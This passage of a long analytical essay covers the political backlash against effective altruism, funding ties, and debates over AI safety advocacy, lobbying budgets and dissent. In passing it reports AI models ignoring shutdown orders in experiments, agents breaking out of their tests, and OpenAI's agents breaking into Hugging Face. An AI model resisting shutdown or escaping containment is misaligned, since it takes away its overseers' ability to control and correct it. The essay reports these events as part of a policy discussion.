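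The White House also circulated a memo against the movement that month. Yáñez-Richards, citing Axios, reports that it described effective altruism as globalist, sectarian and obsessed with catastrophe. It also accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", presumably a reference to the movement's concern for farmed animals.

Trump went further and questioned the loyalty of people who warn about AI. He called the danger a hoax and predicted, without giving evidence, that the public would soon find out "they're working for people" who did not have the country's interests at heart, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026).

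This hostility had other causes besides the campaigns for regulation. Forlini mentions the administration's fears of falling behind China and of a drop in technology shares, and notes that about 70 percent of effective altruists lean left, which makes them an easy target for Republicans. The administration was also fighting Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was evidently thinking of that dispute when he accused people of using effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the armed forces "into submission". The dispute would probably have happened even if nobody had campaigned for SB 1047.

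### Funding ties and the alleged plot

The Stanford Review made the most detailed accusation, alleging that effective altruists planned in advance to use the Hugging Face break-in to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Some of its evidence concerns funding and is easy to accept. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute support Encode, which helped with the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Coefficient Giving is one of the largest donors to Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The article also lists old jobs, forum accounts, friendships and romances.

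In a small field, financial ties to effective altruists are common whether or not anyone is coordinating. If 70 percent of AI safety organisations take money from effective altruists, any four that respond to an event will include at least one recipient more than 99 percent of the time, and all four will be recipients about 24 percent of the time. Finding such ties therefore does little to distinguish a plot from several groups that share a worry and read the same news.

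The article's other evidence is about timing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on an account less than a week old, and Encode's lawyer was among the first to share the post. This is good evidence that Coxon planned his publicity and told some people beforehand, as whistleblowers often do, but not that the same people arranged the bills in Congress, one of which was an amended version of an earlier bill. The article also doesn't claim that effective altruists caused the break-in.

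Sacks's charge against Anthropic is also partly documented and partly speculative. Anthropic supports regulation and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for it. Many of its founders have ties to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who once shared a home with Amodei, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. But SB 1047 counts against the claim that Anthropic spreads fear to burden its competitors. A company with that aim would want rules that small rivals couldn't afford, but the bill exempted those rivals, and Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken it. Anthropic might still benefit from rules that a careful company can meet more cheaply than its large rivals, so commercial interest can't be ruled out.

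Effective altruists have mostly responded by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the movement's ideas are strange enough that people can misunderstand them in good faith, and that it is wrong to equate the movement with AI safety. He treated the attention as an opportunity. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, though this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

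Peter Singer at first thought the Pentagon's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* he points to GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, and notes that Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might take control. This fairly answers the memo's mockery, but it doesn't address whether the movement's AI policies are good.

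The Economist, in an editorial republished by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, thought the administration found it easier to attack the people than their argument. But it agreed with critics that effective altruists reach odd conclusions when they treat morality as a calculation. It also noted that they had probably sped up the technology they feared by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. Some criticism also comes from the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* complains that the philosophy has given very rich people a moral excuse for accumulating money and power.

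The attacks have not obviously worked. Forlini reports that public fear of AI seemed to grow after the attacks began, although the summer's accidents could explain that. Some observers worry that the attacks will divide the parties just as the two sides begin to agree on AI rules. If Republican legislators turned against an audit bill because they saw it as an effective altruist project, that would be political backlash in the strict sense.

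### What would show that advocacy backfired?

Opposition that follows a campaign may have other causes. Companies usually resist rules that cost them money, whoever proposes them. The cryptocurrency industry built Fairshake even though no movement was warning that cryptocurrency might end the world. Leading the Future shares two of Fairshake's largest donors and one of its strategists. Colorado's law on AI discrimination also drew a lawsuit. These cases suggest that AI companies would eventually have organised against regulation even if effective altruists had stayed silent.

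Advocates may still have influenced when the industry organised and whom it attacked. Leading the Future appeared less than a year after the SB 1047 veto, and its first target was a legislator who had written a similar law. Records of what its founders told donors in 2025 could help show whether the campaign for SB 1047 made the industry organise sooner. It probably did if the founders mainly discussed that bill, but it probably mattered less if they mainly discussed Fairshake's success and the number of state bills.

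To show that campaigning made the law worse, a researcher would have to compare places where people demanded strict rules with similar places where they didn't, and count the mild laws that each adopted. A before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose the chance of passing a transparency law rises from 20 to 30 percent in states with a campaign for strict rules, and from 20 to 45 percent in the others. If the states were otherwise alike, the campaign left the law's chances 15 points lower than they would have been, even though they rose. Conversely, pressure from Washington might reduce a law's chances everywhere, but by less where people had campaigned.

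States are not otherwise alike, however. Advocates chose California because the companies are there, which also makes the opposition strongest there.

An experiment would avoid this problem. A campaign group could ask a random half of legislators' offices for a moratorium and the other half only for audits, then compare how many in each half supported the same audit bill. With 200 offices in each half, the experiment could just about detect a difference between 40 and 50 percent support. But legislators talk to each other, so offices asked only for audits would soon hear about the moratorium request. Randomly assigning whole legislatures would solve that, but the United States has only 50 state legislatures, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

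## How effective altruists divide their money, work and opinion

Donors and people choosing a career have to decide what to support without an experiment of that kind. Another $1 million could pay for campaigners who ask for a rule, researchers who work out what it should contain, or engineers who try to make AI safe whatever the law requires. In the formula for a campaign's value, campaigners mainly change *d*, the effect on a rule's chance of passing, and policy researchers mainly change *V*, the rule's value if it passes. The marginal impact of each kind of work depends on how many people already do it.

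*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* argues against putting more into technical work because alignment research often makes models more capable too, outsiders can't study the most advanced models, and a company may ignore a safeguard that would slow it down. A commenter replied that alignment had turned out much easier than people expected, since language models did not resist being shut down. That reply is much less convincing now that models have sometimes ignored orders to shut down in experiments, as they had by 2025, and agents have broken out of their tests, as they did in 2026. But the commenter still seems right that the difficulty of alignment affects which policy work is worth funding. Rules that can delay a dangerous model are the most useful if alignment is hard, while rules against misuse matter more if it is easy.

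### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued for moving people and money into advocacy in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025. He used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own staff of ten, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

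Many researchers also talk to politicians. Green-Lowe assumed that each researcher spends a tenth of their time on this and is half as effective per hour as a full-time advocate, and he still found almost three researchers per advocate. He shared his list only on request, so most readers can't check how he classified people whose jobs combine research and advocacy.

He also thinks most of the research is too far from any decision to be useful. He ranks work by how close it is to whatever would change an AI company's behaviour.

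| Level | Work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Making or enforcing rules | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Persuading officials | Asking a senator's office to support a bill |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing the text of a bill |
| 3 | Commenting on policies or suggesting them | Arguing for a different computing threshold |
| 4 | Theorising | Classifying the risks from AI |

A paper at level 4 affects policy only if somebody turns it into a proposal, somebody else drafts the bill, and an advocate gets a politician to read it. Green-Lowe kept meeting officials who lacked basic facts. In December 2024, staff in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, an official asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

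He argues that the value of research depends on the number of advocates, just as a surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 builders but not to a single builder. In a simple model of this argument, each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction *g*, so *A* advocates and *R* researchers together achieve *A*(1 + *gR*). One more advocate adds 1 + *gR*, and one more researcher adds *gA*. As long as researchers outnumber advocates, the extra advocate adds more, however good the research is. By this model, at least 129 of the 258 people he counted should be advocates.

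In the model, research helps only by making advocates more effective. This leaves out research that companies or officials use directly, and research that shows a rule would do harm. If *V* is negative, extra advocates make things worse, and the researcher who discovers this may be worth more than all of them. The Nunn-Lugar Act also fits poorly with the division between researchers and advocates, because the experts who studied the Soviet arsenal also briefed the senators and helped draft the bill.

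### Green-Lowe's answers to the case for waiting

Some people think the movement should do more research before it campaigns, because it doesn't yet know which policies would help. Green-Lowe answers that some proposals are plainly worthwhile. He says a company should at least have to consult an outsider, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before it releases a billion-dollar model. If anyone still doubts that regulation would help, he asks them to name a specific downside.

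The weakest step in his argument is the claim that almost any AI policy would be much better than none. The fact that AI is dangerous doesn't mean a given rule would reduce the danger. Critics such as Belrose and Ngo had already named specific drawbacks, including a compute overhang and concentrated power. These are much stronger objections to a pause than to an audit, so his answer works best for the milder policies on his list.

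He is more persuasive when he argues that people get better at politics by practising it, and that writing papers is a poor substitute. He would also use recruiters, who charge about 20 percent of a new employee's salary, and would offer funding for several years at a time, since experienced lobbyists with mortgages won't leave a secure job for a six-month grant.

Green-Lowe doubts that competent advocates often do harm. He thinks that a polite person rarely leaves a politician more hostile than before, and that about four hours of training can teach most people to avoid partisan language. He also considers opposition inevitable, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024 and at least one would notice a serious bill. A critic pointed out that company lobbyists work on many subjects, and that some lobbyists at one firm had represented both OpenAI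 and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Green-Lowe replied that he was only counting how many people might spot a bill. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that advocates have no effect on how hard the companies fight.

Another commenter thought advocates had already done political damage by working with the Biden administration, because Republicans then turned against policies they'd had no strong view on. Green-Lowe partly agreed. He thought it had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported, though he found Republican staff in 2025 open to reducing catastrophic risks. His concession weakens his claim that harm is easy to avoid, since the people who lobbied for the order were not rude or incompetent.

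His last reason for starting at once is that laws take a long time. He estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working regulations by October 2027. Building that support first would push the date to about 2030. This is a strong argument for anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2030s, but someone who expects it in 2027 could conclude that a new campaign would finish too late unless a crisis sped things up.

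### The rise and end of CAIP

CAIP was preparing for such a crisis. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* announced a small team led by Thomas Larsen and funded by private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. CAIP drafted a law that would require a licence for the most powerful models, with tests by independent auditors. The law would also set rules on hardware security and liability, and provide emergency powers. An office would keep the technical thresholds up to date. To guard against regulatory capture, the agency would have to publish any exceptions it granted, and a senior official would investigate misconduct.

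The proposal upset some potential allies. A LessWrong commenter described the forum as a "big tent" that included people who put the chance of doom at 0.1 percent and people who were just curious about intelligence. The commenter thought CAIP and similar groups wanted to sacrifice much that these people valued to prevent dangers many of them doubted. The groups also, in the commenter's view, mentioned the side effects of their policies almost solely to play them down. The commenter called this a betrayal of the forum's intellectual standards. Another user replied that they cared about saying what they believed rather than holding a coalition together.

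Someone else suspected that the argument over the bill's details was really about how dangerous AI is. A regulator powerful enough to stop a runaway AI would seem dystopian if it controlled ordinary technology, but might seem reasonable to someone who puts AI in the same class as nuclear weapons. This disagreement probably explains much of the anger on both sides. Another commenter pointed out that it doesn't excuse a badly drafted clause, which would do the same damage whatever its critics' motives.

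Tristan Williams, who worked at CAIP, describes its record in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" means AI safety). Over two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It also promoted smaller measures, such as whistleblower protection. Williams says nobody really knows how much difference the work made.

In the spring of 2025 Green-Lowe published an appeal for donations, saying that CAIP would have to close within 30 days without more money. CAIP stopped most of its work in June. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of crisis CAIP had prepared for.

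Williams at first thought funders had rejected CAIP because they disliked advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, he gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly and put some people in unsuitable jobs, its staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Nobody he consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good. Its closure is therefore only weak evidence that funders oppose blunt campaigning.

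### What the funders pay for

Williams estimates that under 2 percent of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, by which he means work with politicians through organisations set up for lobbying. Funders don't list every grant, and someone familiar with the field guessed that the true share was 2.5 percent. If total spending was $800 million a year, direct advocacy received $20 million of it. The share and the total are both very uncertain. Williams is 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent, and he puts total spending between $400 million and $2 billion, so direct advocacy could have received from $4 million to $300 million a year.

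He also looked up what each funder had said or listed by 2025.

| Funder | Record on direct advocacy |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Recommended a large gift to Americans for Responsible Innovation; listed no others |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Supported several groups, including CAIP and Encode |
| Future of Life Institute | Has its own lobbying arm; had recently funded Encode |
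| Founders Pledge | Does not fund lobbying organisations |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No grants found |
| Longview Philanthropy | None listed, but it doesn't publish most of its grants |

Tax law explains part of this. Donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), the American type of non-profit that can make lobbying its main work, and many foundations can't give to one at all. Williams estimates that such limits make about 38 percent of American giving unavailable to these groups. He and Green-Lowe also blame the funders' hiring. By Williams's count, the main funders employ four academic researchers for every expert in advocacy, and he thinks the researchers are drawn to proposals that resemble their own work.

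A member of Open Philanthropy's staff, writing in a personal capacity, said it had funded AI advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond. The staff member said both had a good record of explaining policy to policymakers and understood the technical problems. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* adds that Americans for Responsible Innovation received large grants from Open Philanthropy for its charitable work as well as its lobbying.

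The staff member cared most about how well people did the work. They wanted advocates to do what they were already good at, because a clumsy campaign could make it harder for others to work on the subject. They also wanted advocates to use arguments that would stand up to scrutiny and to make as few enemies as possible. They approved of a PauseAI protest that handed out a research paper to Meta's employees, but found the demand for a pause "complicated" because the public seemed to support it, while the experts whom politicians consult might be put off. They praised CAIP cautiously, noting that it had less of a track record.

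Open Philanthropy had therefore moved some way from its 2021 doubts about whether policy advocacy would help at all, and was now asking who should do it. The staff member admitted that it had published little of this reasoning and said that an increasingly hostile political environment limited what it could explain. A rejected applicant might therefore not know whether the problem was their message or the quality of their work.

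Smaller donors don't agree on a ranking either. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, one donor would not have funded CSET, an early Open Philanthropy choice, or the Future Society, whose work in Europe excited the Open Philanthropy staff member. A reader replied that the donor's ranking was negatively correlated with their own beliefs, which they had mostly taken from people they trusted.

### What a year of lobbying might buy

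Green-Lowe roughly estimates the value of an AI safety law. If a law has a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, it saves a million lives in expectation. At $1 million a life, that is worth $1 trillion. He estimates that CAIP's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million.

We can extend this estimate from a law to a lobbying campaign by asking how much a year of lobbying would have to raise the law's chance of passing to match a donation to a health charity. At $150,000 a month, a revived CAIP would cost $1.8 million a year. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 360 people with that money, so the lobbying would have to raise the law's chance by 360 in a million, or 0.036 percentage points.

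| Chance that the law prevents a billion deaths | Lives saved in expectation | Rise in the law's chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.0036 points |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.036 points |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.36 points |

The calculation assumes that both the campaign and the law help, so even the last row may be harder to achieve than it looks. If the campaign in the middle row could either raise or lower the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, it would beat the health charity only if it were at least 51.8 percent likely to help. At 51 percent, the health charity is better, and at 49 percent the campaign does harm on average.

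Whether advocacy helps or hurts therefore matters far more than the budget or the cost of saving a life elsewhere. Nobody could measure a change of 0.036 points. Two donors can do this calculation carefully and still give to opposite causes if only one of them expects a backlash.

### A loud minority?

In October 2026, as the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, Abi Olvera argued in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the public was judging the movement by its loudest members. She says one wing of AI safety thinks AI is more than 50 percent likely to wipe out humanity, but that this wing does not speak for most of the field. Most of the people she knows in AI safety work on narrower problems such as chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and many would rather not have the label. She adds that William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, found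 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointing.

Her evidence is mostly personal, and people tend to know others who think as they do. The 2024 EA Survey gives her some indirect support. Highly engaged members rated AI higher than others did, so anyone who hears mainly from them will overestimate how much the whole movement cares about AI. But about a third of respondents gave AI the top rating, which is a large minority. The question was also about resources, not rules, so a respondent could have given AI that rating while opposing a pause and wanting all the money to go to technical research.

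People make conflicting guesses about effective altruists' views on a pause. Barnett thinks that support for slowing AI unites much of the movement. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, which recommends joining PauseAI, likens a pause to a point ten miles down the road from current political debate and places most effective altruists at 9.5 miles. But a commenter on Barnett's post said that the policies PauseAI wants were "definitely not in the majority".

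Olvera could be right about the odds of extinction but wrong about regulation, since someone whose p(doom) is well below 50 percent can still favour a delay. Karnofsky, who is hardly on the movement's fringe, said he would pause AI worldwide if he could. A poll of p(doom) would not measure support for a delay, and a poll only about "regulation" would group supporters of incident reports with supporters of a worldwide halt.

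Olvera also suspects that many in the pessimistic wing privately put the odds below 50 percent and exaggerate to make people act. Soares had complained of the opposite, that very frightened people sound calm to keep their credibility. Some people probably do each, and a politician who suspects either will find it harder to judge what the movement believes.

### How the movement treats dissent

When Barnett posted his overshoot argument and his other unpopular views in April 2024, one reader thanked him for keeping such perspectives in the discussion. Greenblatt, who had just argued against him, seconded the thanks.

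A year later Barnett left Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and with two colleagues started Mechanize, a company that aims to help automate all ordinary work. Barnett wrote that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for this. Commenters identified her as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. He said that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united the community more than its other principles did, and that such reactions resembled those of a cult.

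One commenter called the cult comparison lazy, because anyone who disagrees with a group can make it. The commenter also said the disagreement was no longer academic, because Barnett was now speeding up AI as well as arguing for it. The commenter's analogy was that a university can let philosophers argue that life is not worth living, but the police should still arrest murderers.

Others objected to Barnett's use of Epoch's resources. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch millions of dollars, and critics thought it wrong to use knowledge gained there to accelerate AI. Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding and would make no substantial use of Epoch's data or tools. He also said he owed no lasting loyalty to past donors' opinions. A defender added that Barnett could hardly have betrayed the cause of slowing AI, because he had publicly argued against it for at least two and a half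 years. A more careful critic accepted much of this but feared that funders would now hesitate to support forecasting groups whose staff held varied views.

Several people who disagreed with Barnett about AI thought that Elmore had treated him unfairly, and at least one urged readers not to vote Barnett's comment below zero. Some also said that effective altruists often regard PauseAI as fringe, and that Elmore had lost influence in the movement by breaking its norms of debate. The movement would probably treat its best-known campaigner better if slowing AI were a sacred value. The contrast between 2024 and 2025 suggests that members tolerate arguments for faster AI but become much angrier when somebody acts on them.

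The votes on Tabarrok's essay against AI regulation show milder disapproval. On the EA Forum, the essay had 19 points, while the leading reply, which called it too pessimistic, had 41. On LessWrong, the essay had 40 points and Kokotajlo's critical comment had 62. Readers clearly preferred the critics, but the essay kept positive scores on both sites and drew 41 comments on LessWrong alone. A positive net score can still include many downvotes, and a writer who sees those may decide not to publish the next argument. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* warns that people who propose a policy and treat anyone who raises its drawbacks as an opponent are probably doing something closer to propaganda than deliberation.

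Many of the people in this dispute stand to gain if their side wins. Barnett's company will probably do better if governments leave AI alone. Green-Lowe began his series by asking for donations to his own organisation, where Williams had worked. One commenter on Williams's essay suspected that the movement's reluctance to put pressure on AI companies had something to do with Moskovitz's investments and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. The commenter thought both men were sincere, but that funders hire people who already share their outlook, which creates a subtler bias. Williams thought it more likely that some funders trust the companies to behave responsibly.

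Another commenter argued that MIRI's staff have an even stronger financial motive than Mechanize's staff do, because their skills are of little use elsewhere. Someone who often disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares called this nonsense, arguing that either could probably earn over $1 million a year at an AI company, and that a company racing to build AGI would value their endorsement at billions.
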